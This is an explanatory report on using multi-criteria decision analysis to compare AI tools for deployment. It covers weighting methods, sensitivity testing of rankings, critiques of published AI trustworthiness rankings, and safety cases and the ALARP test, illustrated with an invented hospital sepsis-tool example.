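*Q* = ½ (*S* − *S*best) / (*S*worst − *S*best) + ½ (*R* − *R*best) / (*R*worst − *R*best)

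A lower *Q* is better. The second half penalises an option for doing very badly on one criterion, but only in proportion to that criterion's weight.

PROMETHEE is an outranking method, which means that it builds a ranking from comparisons between pairs of options. For each pair and each criterion, the analyst records a preference *P* between 0 and 1 for the better option. In the simplest version any lead counts as 1. In others, small leads count as 0 and larger ones rise gradually to 1. An option's net flow is its average weighted preference over its rivals minus their average preference over it:

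φ(*a*) = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ [π(*a*, *b*) − π(*b*, *a*)], where π(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*a*, *b*)

and *n* is the number of options. Since *P* cannot exceed 1, a disastrous result costs no more than one that is just bad enough to reach the limit.

The table shows these methods' results for the hospital's scores from 0 to 100, using the simplest version of PROMETHEE. A higher number is better except under VIKOR.

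| Invented hospital example, safety weighted at 0.08 and no floor | Weighted sum | TOPSIS | VIKOR | PROMETHEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.8 | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| B | 63.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| C | 43.2 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| D | 70.4 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

All four methods rank D, the unsafe tool, first. TOPSIS also ranks A above B, because A's high reliability puts it far from the worst point. VIKOR was the most likely of the four to keep D out of first place, since half its result depends on each tool's largest weighted shortfall. D's largest is 0.096, on fairness, where its gap is two points wider than B's. Its shortfall on safety, from silent faults, is 0.08, the most that safety's weight allows, so it doesn't affect that half of the result. In PROMETHEE, D scores below every other tool on safety, but the margin would be the same if 0.9% of its faults passed silently instead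 of 4%.

In the weighted sum, B would rank above D if the panel gave safety about 41 points instead of 20. A panel might well do that, but the hospital's protection against a dangerous tool would then depend on one rough judgement about points. With the floor and the original weights, all four methods rank B first, A second and C third, so in this example the floor matters much more than the choice of method.

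ELECTRE, another outranking method, is different because most versions allow a veto. Option *a* outranks *b* if two conditions hold:

1. The criteria on which *a* is at least as good as *b* carry enough of the total weight.
2. On no criterion is *a* worse than *b* by more than a stated limit, however small that criterion's weight.

Suppose the hospital requires at least half of the weight and sets a veto limit of two percentage points on the difference in silent faults. D meets the first condition against every rival, with 92% of the weight against A and 52% against B and C. The veto stops it from outranking any of them, because its rate of silent faults is more than three points higher than theirs. But none outranks D either, since B and C have only 48% of the weight against it and A has 8%. ELECTRE leaves D incomparable with the rest, and the hospital still has to decide what to do about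 it.

A veto also depends on which other tools are available. If every tool let 4% or 5% of faults pass without a warning, no two tools would differ by two points, so the veto would never apply, but the floor would exclude them all.

### Choosing a method

For a deployer that has set its floors and has a few options left, the weighted sum is usually the best choice. People can check it with a calculator and trace every total back to trade-offs the panel accepted. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* also uses it so that people without technical training can follow the calculation.

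A weighted sum also lets deployers compare benefit with cost. If B cost £40,000 a year more than A, the hospital could ask whether a 20-point lead, equal to four percentage points of reliability, was worth the extra money. The Government Analysis Function points out that outranking methods produce only an order, so they cannot support this comparison. It also says that, for UK public spending, government policy allows MCDA only for reducing a long list of options to a shortlist, which analysts must then assess using cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

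PROMETHEE is a better choice when small differences mean little. The hospital tested too few patients to distinguish a fairness gap of 3 points from one of 4, and it could set PROMETHEE to ignore differences of that size. A weighted sum gives B 6 points more than C for the same difference. ELECTRE suits a deployer that cannot justify an absolute minimum but would refuse an option far worse than the others on an important property. It also suits one that would rather mark two options as incomparable than accept a doubtful order.

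VIKOR is useful when several heavily weighted properties matter and the deployer wants to avoid a serious shortfall on any of them. In the original comparison, the weighted sum puts A only 6 points ahead of C. VIKOR separates them more clearly (0.55 against 1.00) because C has the worst result on the criterion that carries half the total weight. TOPSIS is less useful for choosing a product because few people can interpret a distance across four or five criteria. It is more useful when a developer wants a quick shortlist from hundreds of similar versions of one model.

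Popularity is a poor guide to choosing a method. *Widely Used Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Methods* (Danielson, 2026) compared methods by web presence, academic use and reported practical use. AHP came first on all six measures, followed by TOPSIS, PROMETHEE and VIKOR, while ELECTRE's use was more specialised or regional. Danielson warns that the ranking measures visibility, not quality, and that branding may partly explain it. A deployer that picks a well-known method is therefore less likely to choose ELECTRE, which has a veto.

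When several methods agree, as four did on D, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The methods use the same scores and weights, so any mistake in those carries into every result.

### Published rankings of AI systems

Researchers have applied these methods to AI systems many times, but the published rankings give deployers little help with trustworthiness. Some use real measurements of only one property, and others cover several properties but use expert opinion or invented figures instead of measurements.

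*A Comprehensive Evaluation and Benchmarking of Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Diagnosis* belongs to the first group. It used PROMETHEE to rank 19 image-recognition networks on ten criteria, then applied VIKOR to the same data as a check. The results were measured, but the criteria overlap heavily. Classification error is 100% minus accuracy, the false-negative rate is 100% minus sensitivity, and the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity, so six of the ten criteria are three measurements counted twice. Three more describe correct and incorrect diagnoses, and the tenth is the size of the network. The ranking may identify an accurate network, but it doesn't weigh accuracy against privacy, explainability or fairness.

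*OptiSelect and EnShap* has the same limitation. It applied TOPSIS to models that predict strokes, using accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are right), recall (the share of true cases found) and the F1 score (an average of precision and recall). A hospital would probably learn more from precision and recall separately, since false alarms and missed strokes have very different consequences.

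Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026), in the journal *Array*, consider a problem closer to a deployer's, in which a medical institution chooses among ten diagnostic models that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They rank the models by five methods (the weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE) under four sets of weights meant to reflect realistic settings, then vary the weights further. This design is good for testing how much the choice of method matters. However, the models' results are simulated, so the rankings are evidence about the methods and not about any product. None of the five methods normally includes a veto, and the four criteria leave out privacy and safety.

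The case study in *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* also uses invented results. It compares an accurate diagnostic system that needs a lot of patient data with a less accurate one that protects privacy and treats groups more equally. On a scale from 1 to 4, the first system gets 4 for accuracy and 2 each for privacy and fairness. The second gets 3 for accuracy and 4 each for privacy and fairness. With weights chosen to illustrate five clinical settings, the second system ranks higher in four. The first ranks higher only in emergency medicine, where it scores 3.4 and the second scores 3.3.

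That narrow result depends on the weights and also on treating every step on the scoring scale as equal, which a weighted sum does. The paper describes the scores as ordinal, meaning that they show which result is better but not by how much, and wrongly says that a weighted sum needs only an ordinal scale. The totals in emergency medicine imply a weight of 0.7 for accuracy. If experts thought the second system's accuracy was closer to the first's and raised its score from 3 to 3.5, the order of the scores would stay the same, but the second system would win by 3.65 to 3.4. A deployer that uses grades has to ask whether the steps between them are equally valuable, as the hospital did for its data fields.

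*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) ranks seven models. Newer models have since replaced them, so only the method is still of interest. Seven experts compared the importance of fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety using hesitant fuzzy AHP, a version of AHP that let them give a range, such as "at least high importance", when they were unsure. They then rated each model from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and a weighted sum of the ratings gave each model's total. Fairness received the highest weight and explainability the lowest.

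GPT-4o came first with 6.77, followed by GPT-3.5 with 5.82. Aksoy and colleagues tested eleven sets of weights, including some that gave a single criterion 99% of the total, and GPT-4o won every time, which they present as a sign of robustness. But if GPT-4o wins with almost all the weight on any one criterion, the experts must have rated it at least as high as its rivals on every criterion, so no choice of weights could have changed the winner.

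The order at the bottom is much less secure. Mistral Large 2 got 4.94 and DeepSeek V3 got 4.99, and the paper is inconsistent about which came last. If one of the seven experts had rated Mistral one point higher on each criterion, its total would have risen by about 0.14 and the two would have changed places. The final totals don't show how uncertain they are, because the method records the experts' hesitation as ranges but replaces each range with its midpoint before calculating the weights.

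Nobody measured the models' behaviour for this ranking. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on expert judgement, used the same group for both steps and did not adapt the criteria to a particular application. Experts who already trusted GPT-4o could have rated it highly on everything, and the calculation would not have revealed it.

Researchers have also begun to build general indices of trustworthiness. *Multi-Dimensional Model Integrity and Responsibility Assessment Index and Scoring Framework* (2026) combines explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy and sustainability for models that use tabular data in high-stakes fields. A deployer could find the component results useful, but any single index reflects someone's judgement about the relative importance of the properties, so the deployer would still need to apply its own weights.

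### Whether the values can be added at all

Some philosophers would object to combining scores for different values into a total. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* recounts Isaiah Berlin's view that many important values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. On this view, a formula that converts a patient's privacy into percentage points of reliability misrepresents both. Berlin also thought that even the right choice between conflicting values sometimes involves a real loss.

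The same paper attributes to Joseph Raz the view that people can still make rough or partial comparisons between values that lack a common scale. Ruth Chang adds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Suppose the hospital's panel cannot say whether tool A or tool B is better. If the tools were exactly equal, the smallest improvement to A, such as one more case caught in every 1,000, would make A better. Most people who found the choice hard would still find it hard after that improvement. A weighted sum cannot represent their position, because it always produces either a higher total for one tool or a tie, and the smallest improvement breaks a tie.

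The totals can also look more exact than the evidence behind them. B leads A by 70 to 50, but that lead depends on B catching 86% of cases. If B's true rate were 82%, with the other results unchanged, B's total would also be 50. The hospital's test on 200 cases cannot rule out that lower rate. Better measurement could solve this problem, unlike Berlin's, but it gives critics another reason to distrust the totals.

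Supporters of MCDA reply that the numbers are meant to structure deliberation, not replace it. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* holds that no calculation can settle a conflict between incommensurable values, and that MCDA makes the trade-offs explicit so people can discuss and justify them. The Government Analysis Function similarly says that MCDA indicates which decision would be consistent with people's stated preferences, and warns that it rarely captures everything relevant.

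This is a good reply when people can answer the questions behind the weights. The panel can say that it would accept two more missed cases in every 100 to keep 30 data fields inside the hospital without believing that privacy and reliability are the same kind of thing. The hospital has to choose anyway. If it buys B instead of A, it accepts four more missed cases in every 100 in return for other benefits, whether or not anyone calculates a total. Without weights, it would make the same exchange, but others would have less chance to see it and object.

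The reply is weaker when panel members cannot answer, or answer differently each time. An analyst who insists on a number will get one, but it will not reflect a settled preference. The paper itself suggests that outranking methods may suit such cases better. One of these methods, ELECTRE, can classify two tools as incomparable, which is less misleading than giving one a small lead in a weighted sum. The hospital must then find another way to choose, however, and discussion among the panel may not produce a better reason for choosing a tool than that small lead.

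Weighted scoring fails when the highest total wins automatically. If tender rules require the buyer to choose the highest-scoring bid, deliberation stops once the buyer has set the weights and scored the bids, and a lead of half a point is as decisive as a lead of 20. Weighted scoring can also fail when people are free to adjust the numbers. The UK guide recommends checking whether the ranking matches what the group expected. This can expose a mistake, but a group can also keep changing its weights until its favourite wins. The hospital should keep a record of its first set of weights and the reason for every change.

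Berlin's point about loss also still holds despite the reply. A total of 70 does not show that B will miss some patients whose sepsis A would have caught. The hospital can report that loss next to the total, so that the people who approve the purchase know what they are giving up.

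## Testing how far a ranking depends on its weights

In the invented hospital example, tool B beats tool A by 70 points to 50 when scored with one panel's weights. Another panel, or the same panel answering a different kind of question, would probably have given different weights. A sensitivity analysis changes a calculation's inputs to see whether the result changes. If B wins under every set of weights that the panel's members would defend, the hospital can stop refining the weights. If a slight change to one weight puts A first, the panel has to think harder about that weight.

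### Finding the tipping points

The simplest test is to change one weight at a time. Because the weights sum to 1, the others must shrink as that one grows. Suppose reliability has a weight of *w* and fairness, privacy and explainability share the rest equally. The totals are 100*w* for A, 60*w* + 66.7(1 − *w*) for B and 93.3(1 − *w*) for C.

| Invented hospital example: reliability weight | A | B | C | First |
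|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (all four equal) | 25 | 65 | 70 | C |
| 0.31 | 31 | 65 | 65 | B and C tie |
| 0.50 | 50 | 63 | 47 | B |
| 0.625 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 35 | A and B tie |
| 0.75 | 75 | 62 | 23 | A |

C leads below about 0.31, B leads from there to 0.625, and A leads above that. The two boundaries are tipping points, the weights at which the top-ranked option changes. An analyst can find the tie between any two options directly. If *a* is better than *b* on the criterion whose weight varies, and *b* is better on the rest, they tie at

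*w*\* = [*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)] / {[*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)] + [*v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*)]}

where *v* is the score on that criterion and *r* is the weighted average score on the others. For A and B, this gives 66.7 / (66.7 + 40) = 0.625.

The answer depends on how the other criteria share the remaining weight. If they keep the panel's proportions of 60, 20 and 20, B leads when reliability's weight is between 0.12 and 0.67. The panel's weight of 0.50 is well inside both ranges. The panel gave reliability 100 points and the other three improvements 100 in total. Reliability's weight would pass the upper limit, and A would win, only if those three together deserved fewer than 50.

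A committee whose members disagree about weights can use tipping points to find which disagreements affect the choice. With the other weights equal, a member who gives reliability 0.35 and one who gives it 0.60 both get B, so they don't need to settle their difference. Members at 0.2 and 0.7 do, because the first gets C and the second gets A. B is a reasonable compromise for these two. It ranks second for both, and by their own weights each would lose less than 10 points by accepting it. The first would lose 55 points if the hospital bought A, and the second would lose 42 if it bought C.

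### Two other cases

*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* tests its two hypothetical diagnostic systems in the same way. The more accurate system ranks first only if accuracy has more than about two thirds of the weight. With a weight of 0.60 for accuracy in outpatient care, the more private and fairer system still scores higher, at 3.4 to 3.2. The paper assumes equal weights for privacy and fairness, but dividing their weight differently wouldn't change the ranking, because each system's privacy grade equals its fairness grade.

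At the tipping point, one grade of accuracy is worth as much as two grades of privacy and two of fairness together. A committee can discuss that trade-off more easily than a weight of 0.67. But the tipping point is only as reliable as the grades. It would rise to 0.80 if the fairer system's accuracy grade were 3.5 instead of 3.

A decision in Denver in the 1970s shows how close an apparently neutral choice of weights can be to a tipping point. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh new police ammunition's power to stop an attacker against the injuries it caused. Dawes (1979) recounts in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested equal weights. The city accepted the resulting bullet, which had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to cause injury.

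McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, puts the tipping points at weights of 0.33 and 0.54 for stopping power. Equal weights of 0.50 were only 0.04 below the upper one. Above 0.54, the winning bullet had the most stopping power and the worst injury score of the three that could win. Equal weights settled the argument, but a member who valued stopping power slightly more had good reason to object.

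### How widely to vary the weights

The result of a sensitivity test can depend on the range of weights it covers. *HugSelect* (2026), a framework for choosing among AI models, varies weights by 20% in each direction and warns users if the recommendation is sensitive to the change. In the hospital example, reliability's weight would vary between 0.40 and 0.60, and B would pass the test. A 20% range seems too narrow as a general rule, because different ways of asking the same people can change their weights by much more than that. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* reports that its chosen methods won 98.5% of sensitivity tests in one case and 94.3% in another. Such percentages can reassure a deployer only if the tests included weights that its critics might propose.

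Changing the weights sometimes barely affects the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents run an online store, normally gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The top four models and the bottom one kept their places when reliability's share rose to 40%, and also when only business results counted. The published totals imply that the leader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the best results for both business and reliability, so no division of weight between those two criteria could have displaced it. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had similar scores in the middle of the ranking, swapped places.

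In other rankings, the weights affect which candidate comes first but not which ones are near the top. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks language models by how far they adapt the register of their answers to a prompt. The same four models ranked highest under every combined scoring rule, but the order of the top three depended on the weights. Deployers can use such a ranking to draw up a shortlist, but not to make a final choice.

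### Sampling many sets of weights

Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA), which Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced for groups of decision-makers, covers them by drawing whole sets of weights at random. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, describe the procedure:

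1. Draw a set of weights from those considered possible.
2. Calculate each option's total and rank the options.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often each option takes each place.

In SMAA, an option's rank acceptability index for a given place is the share of draws in which it takes that place. Its central weight vector is the average of the weights that put it first, and describes the priorities that would lead a typical supporter to choose it. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies SMAA to rankings of countries, giving each country a probability for every place instead of one fixed position.

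The table applies the method to the invented hospital example, using exact formulas instead of random draws. In the first column, every possible set of weights is equally likely. The second column includes only the sets that match the panel's order, with reliability first, fairness second, and the other two properties in either order. The central weights are for the first column and may not sum to 1 because of rounding.

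| Invented hospital example | First place, any weights | First place, panel's order | Central weight: reliability | Fairness | Privacy and explainability together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 15% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| B | 35% | 85% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 59% | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

C wins most often when the hospital knows nothing about the panel's preferences, but almost never when it knows their order. To rule out C, the hospital needs to be confident that the panel ranks reliability first and fairness second, but it doesn't need precise weights.

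### Steinle's preference sampling

Steinle, of the US research organisation MITRE, applied a similar method, called preference sampling, to language models. For each set of weights drawn, the method adds up each model's weighted scores, and the model with the highest total wins. A model's trustworthiness score is the percentage of draws it wins. Steinle used published results for 21 models from TrustLLM, a test suite that measures six characteristics, and for eight models from DecodingTrust. These models, which include GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, so the results are useful as evidence about the method but not as buying advice.

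Removing dominated models never cut the field by more than half. When Steinle took simple averages of the detailed measures, 11 of TrustLLM's 21 models remained, but all 21 remained when the dominance check also covered those measures. In DecodingTrust, seven of eight remained. Sampling weights always left one model, but so does any method that picks the model with the most wins, unless there is a tie. The winner's share of the draws is more informative. With no characteristic favoured, GPT-4 came first on TrustLLM in only 44.8% of the draws, so it lost under most of the sampled weights.

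Even after up to 100 million draws, only five of the 11 undominated models in TrustLLM and four of the seven in DecodingTrust had come first. A weighted sum can permanently exclude an undominated option, although Steinle finds the result surprising and expects every undominated model to win if the sample is large enough. For example, if three options score 100 and 0, 40 and 40, and 0 and 100 on two criteria, none dominates another. But when the weights sum to 1, the middle option always totals 40 and one of the others always totals at least 50. The same pattern appears in the Denver decision, where Dawes counts eight undominated bullets and McClelland finds that only three could win, whatever the weights.

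A model that never wins a draw can still be a reasonable choice. Someone who wants to avoid a very bad result on either criterion could sensibly choose the option with 40 and 40, so Steinle goes too far in concluding that models which never win should not count as trustworthy. Counting only wins also ignores how well an option ranks when it doesn't win. Baidu's ERNIE had the second-best average of the 21 models in TrustLLM but won no draws, while Open-Assistant had the 17th-best average and won 9.8% of draws, helped by the best fairness result. Steinle recognises that the method may penalise frequent runners-up. A deployer can correct for this by also checking each option's average rank across the draws, which Pelegrina and Pelissari call its expected ranking.

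### Where the sampled weights come from

Steinle draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that sum to 1. The user sets one number, α, for each criterion. The average weight on criterion *i* is

*α*ᵢ / (*α*₁ + … + *α*ₙ)

and larger values of α keep the draws closer to that average. If every α is 1, all sets of weights are equally likely. Raising the value for privacy from 1 to 2 in TrustLLM increases its average weight from 0.17 to 0.29. This was enough to put Llama 2 first, with 44.0% of the draws. At a value of 10, Llama 2 won 99.3%.

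The percentages therefore partly reflect what the analyst assumed. Even treating all weights as equally likely favours options that do well when the criteria count equally, and the results depend on how the analyst divides the criteria. If the hospital split privacy into two criteria, privacy's average share of the weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 before anyone had expressed a preference.

*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) builds the distribution from people's judgements instead. Decision-makers compare pairs of options they know well. The analyst discards any set of weights that contradicts a firm preference, then gives each remaining set a probability based on how close it is to a reference set inferred from the answers. This is a better basis for percentages than assuming all weights are equally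 likely. For a small panel, drawing only weights that fit an order everyone accepts is simpler and probably good enough.

### Uncertain scores

SMAA can also draw the scores at random from distributions that reflect how well the deployer has measured each result. It then calculates a confidence factor for each option, which is the probability that the option comes first under its own central weights. If the scores were exact, this would be 100% for any option that can come first in a weighted sum, so a lower figure is a sign that the measurements need improving.

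In the hospital example, uncertainty about the scores matters more than uncertainty about the weights. A rough calculation holds the panel's weights and the value of each percentage point fixed, and assumes that the tools' test errors are independent and as large as a test on 200 sepsis cases would produce. Under these assumptions, B beats A in only a little over 60% of random draws of the scores. Most of the uncertainty comes from the fairness gap, so testing more patients would help the hospital more than discussing the weights further.

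Measurement errors also move the tipping points. If B's true detection rate were 84% instead of 86%, A would overtake B at a reliability weight of 0.53 instead of 0.625, with the other three weights equal. The hospital should report a tipping point as a range when the scores behind it are uncertain.

### Equal weights as a benchmark

A deployer might try to avoid choosing weights by giving every criterion the same one, and research on prediction offers some support for this. Dawes describes attempts to predict professors' later ratings of 111 psychology graduate students from the students' test scores, previous grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Predictions using equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgements. *A Kernel Score Perspective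 on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) notes that equal weights are also often hard to beat when combining forecasts.

Fitted weights can do worse than equal weights because they also fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says they need about 15 or 20 cases per predictor to do better. With 861 psychiatric patients and 11 predictors, fitted weights scored 0.46 and equal weights 0.34. Equal weights require measures on a common scale, a known direction for each measure, and no strong negative correlations between measures.

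The last condition usually fails when a deployer chooses among undominated options, because an option that is better on one criterion must be worse on another. *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) gives an example with eight cars and four criteria. The correlations between criteria were all positive across the eight cars, but removing the four dominated cars changed one of them from 0.06 to −0.89. With the buyer's weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the best remaining car scored 78.7. Equal weights picked a different car, which scored 65.1 under the buyer's weights, even though the two sets of totals had a correlation of 0.90. A high correlation between rankings therefore gives little assurance to a buyer who needs only the top choice to be right.

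Getting the order of the weights right often matters more than their exact size. McClelland cites a comparison of 24 cars on 11 criteria in which the best car scored 68 points under a motoring club's own weights. Weights based only on the club's order of importance also put that car first, while equal weights put first a car that scored 59 under the club's weights. In simulations reported in *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, weights based on ratios, which require more detailed judgements, did better than weights based on rank order at some levels of random error.

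Equal weights are more useful as a benchmark than as a decision rule. If they produce the same winner as the panel's weights, the choice probably doesn't depend much on the panel. In the hospital example, C wins under equal weights, but under the panel's weights it scores 26 points less than B, a loss equivalent to about five percentage points of reliability. The choice of B therefore depends on the panel's judgement that catching sepsis matters most, and the hospital should be ready to defend that judgement.

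### Stable rankings that are still wrong

These tests show whether the weights affect the choice, but not whether the weights are right. In the sampling table, B ranks first under 85% of the weights considered, which doesn't mean it has an 85% chance of being the best tool for patients. Another panel that gave reliability only 0.15 and split the rest equally would choose C, and would still choose C if that weight rose to 0.25. Both panels' rankings would be stable, and *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* acknowledges that there is no neutral rule for deciding which weighting is correct.

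Varying the weights also cannot reveal a missing criterion. If the hospital had never measured silent faults, it would have kept the unsafe tool D in the comparison. D would then rank first whenever reliability's weight was above about 0.36, with the other weights equal. The panel's weight of 0.50 is well above that, so the choice of D would have looked secure.

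## Justifying a trade-off in a safety case

In the invented hospital example, tool B ranks first with the panel's weights. Ranking first doesn't make B good enough to use on patients, because a poor tool can rank first if the others are worse. To justify using B, the hospital needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

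Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters in Britain. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor, the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough factory and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Aerospace, railways and defence also use safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that they play a growing part in the safety policies of leading AI developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes them as a goal the company is still working towards, and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

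### The parts of a case

A safety case has five main parts:

- A claim is a statement that someone could show to be false, such as "fewer than 1% of faults pass without a warning".
- The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.
- The evidence consists of test results, records, analyses and expert opinion.
- The context fixes what a claim covers, such as the wards, the software version and the alarm threshold.
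- The assumptions are statements that the authors rely on without proving them, for example that a nurse is always free to answer an alert.

In *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, Despotou and Kelly stress that a safety case needs evidence to support its argument and that the argument must explain the evidence. They also point out that a safety argument needs a context, since almost any system is unsafe if people misuse it.

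Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, because gaps are hard to spot in long prose. Despotou and Kelly reproduce a passage from a real safety case that consists largely of references to other sections, and it is hard to tell what the passage claims. The usual notation is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) sets out its current rules. The main claim goes at the top. The strategy for supporting it and the smaller claims that the strategy requires go below, and each branch ends in evidence. Context and assumptions appear beside the claims they qualify, and a separate symbol marks claims that still lack support.

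Despotou and Kelly give the example of software that controls a factory press. The top claim is that the control logic has no faults. The claim in one branch is that the software meets every safety requirement, such as halting the press if its controls jam. The claim in another is that the software is free of every hazard the engineers identified, such as the press closing unexpectedly. The evidence includes test results and an analysis of how an operator's hand could get trapped. A critic who suspects that the engineers overlooked a hazard can see that the second branch depends on their list being complete.

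Despotou and Kelly describe a UK defence standard that requires at least three versions of the case, written after the requirements are clear, after the initial design, and before the system enters service. A buyer such as the hospital can adapt this by writing a first version before its trials, so that it knows what evidence it needs while it can still collect it.

### Acceptable or best

A weighted ranking compares options, while a safety case is used to judge whether one option is acceptable. The top-ranked tool in a tender could still be unacceptable if all the tools are, and a safety case would not help the hospital choose between B and C if both were acceptable. The hospital therefore needs the ranking to choose a tool and the safety case to justify using it.

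Someone who disagrees with a weighted ranking can propose other weights, and the totals will change by a few points. If a critic shows that one claim in a safety case is unsupported, and the top claim depends on it, then the top claim is unsupported too, however good the other results are. Suppose the hospital claimed that B was safe on every ward but had tested it only on adults. A critic could accept all the test results and still show that they don't support the claim for the children's ward. The hospital would then have to test B on children or limit its claim to adults.

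*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies claims and arguments of this kind. It includes claims that hold only under stated constraints, which suit a deployer that can restrict where and how it uses a product. It also includes comparative arguments, so a ranking can serve as evidence within a safety case. The ranking would support the claim that B is better than C for the hospital's purposes, but not the claim that B is safe.

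### Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

A safety case also needs a standard for what counts as acceptable. British health and safety law generally requires organisations to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides risks into three bands, which its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

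HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. An organisation may run a risk in the middle band only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable and normally need no further reduction. HSE suggests that the middle band should run from a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million up to 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for workers.

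For the middle band, the test comes from a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. It compares the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The organisation must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* emphasises that this weights the decision towards safety. Spending £1 million would clearly be disproportionate to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

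UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from a pipeline operators' association, expresses the test as a formula. An organisation can refuse a measure if

cost / benefit > DF

where DF is the disproportion factor, a number above 1 that rises with the risk. HSE has no fixed method for setting it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures given to a 1987 public inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

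Suppose that tool B in the invented hospital example has 500 faults a year and gives no warning of four of them. A separate monitor would catch three of those four. If the hospital values the harm from each at £20,000, the monitor's benefit is £60,000 a year. A monitor costing £100,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but with a factor of 2 the hospital would have to buy it, because the cost is about 1.7 times the benefit. If the monitor cost £150,000 a year, the cost would be 2.5 times the benefit, and the hospital could refuse to buy it if the risk to patients was low but not if it was high.

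In weighted-sum terms, a factor of 2 doubles the weight of safety against money. This makes the rule strict, but it also makes the result sensitive to a rough estimate of harm. If the harm from each silent fault were £10,000 instead of £20,000, even the £100,000 monitor would fail the test with a factor of 2. HSE therefore expects organisations to vary their assumptions, especially when they use the calculation to refuse a measure. It does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument. Its inspectors usually compare what an organisation does with recognised good practice, but they look more closely at new technologies, where good practice may not exist yet.

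HSE does not expect organisations to remove all risk or to use the best controls on the market regardless of cost. The hospital therefore doesn't have to choose tool C just because it lets only 0.4% of faults pass silently, half of B's rate. C also misses more sepsis than B, so switching from B to C might increase the total risk to patients.

The test has a weaker legal basis than the guidance suggests. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, from a trade magazine for safety professionals, points out that the 1949 court had too little evidence to apply the gross disproportion test. When the House of Lords considered the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in *Marshall v Gotham* a few years later, none of the judges used the phrase "gross disproportion". HSE still applies the test, so the organisations it supervises have to meet it.

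### Whether lost privacy or explainability is a cost

A measure that makes an AI system safer can also reduce privacy. Suppose the vendor could detect silent faults remotely if the hospital sent it more patient data. The hospital might refuse, arguing that the lost privacy is part of the sacrifice. The test's wording gives this argument some support, since "trouble" is vague and HSE's paraphrase adds "or otherwise termed costs".

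The examples in official guidance suggest that lost privacy should not count as a sacrifice, because they are all burdens on the organisation that has the duty. The Ministry of Defence (2019) counts the cost of installing, operating and maintaining a measure. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that organisations normally express the sacrifice in money and subtract any savings of their own, such as lower replacement costs. If lost privacy counted, the hospital could avoid a safety duty by pointing to a loss that patients would bear.

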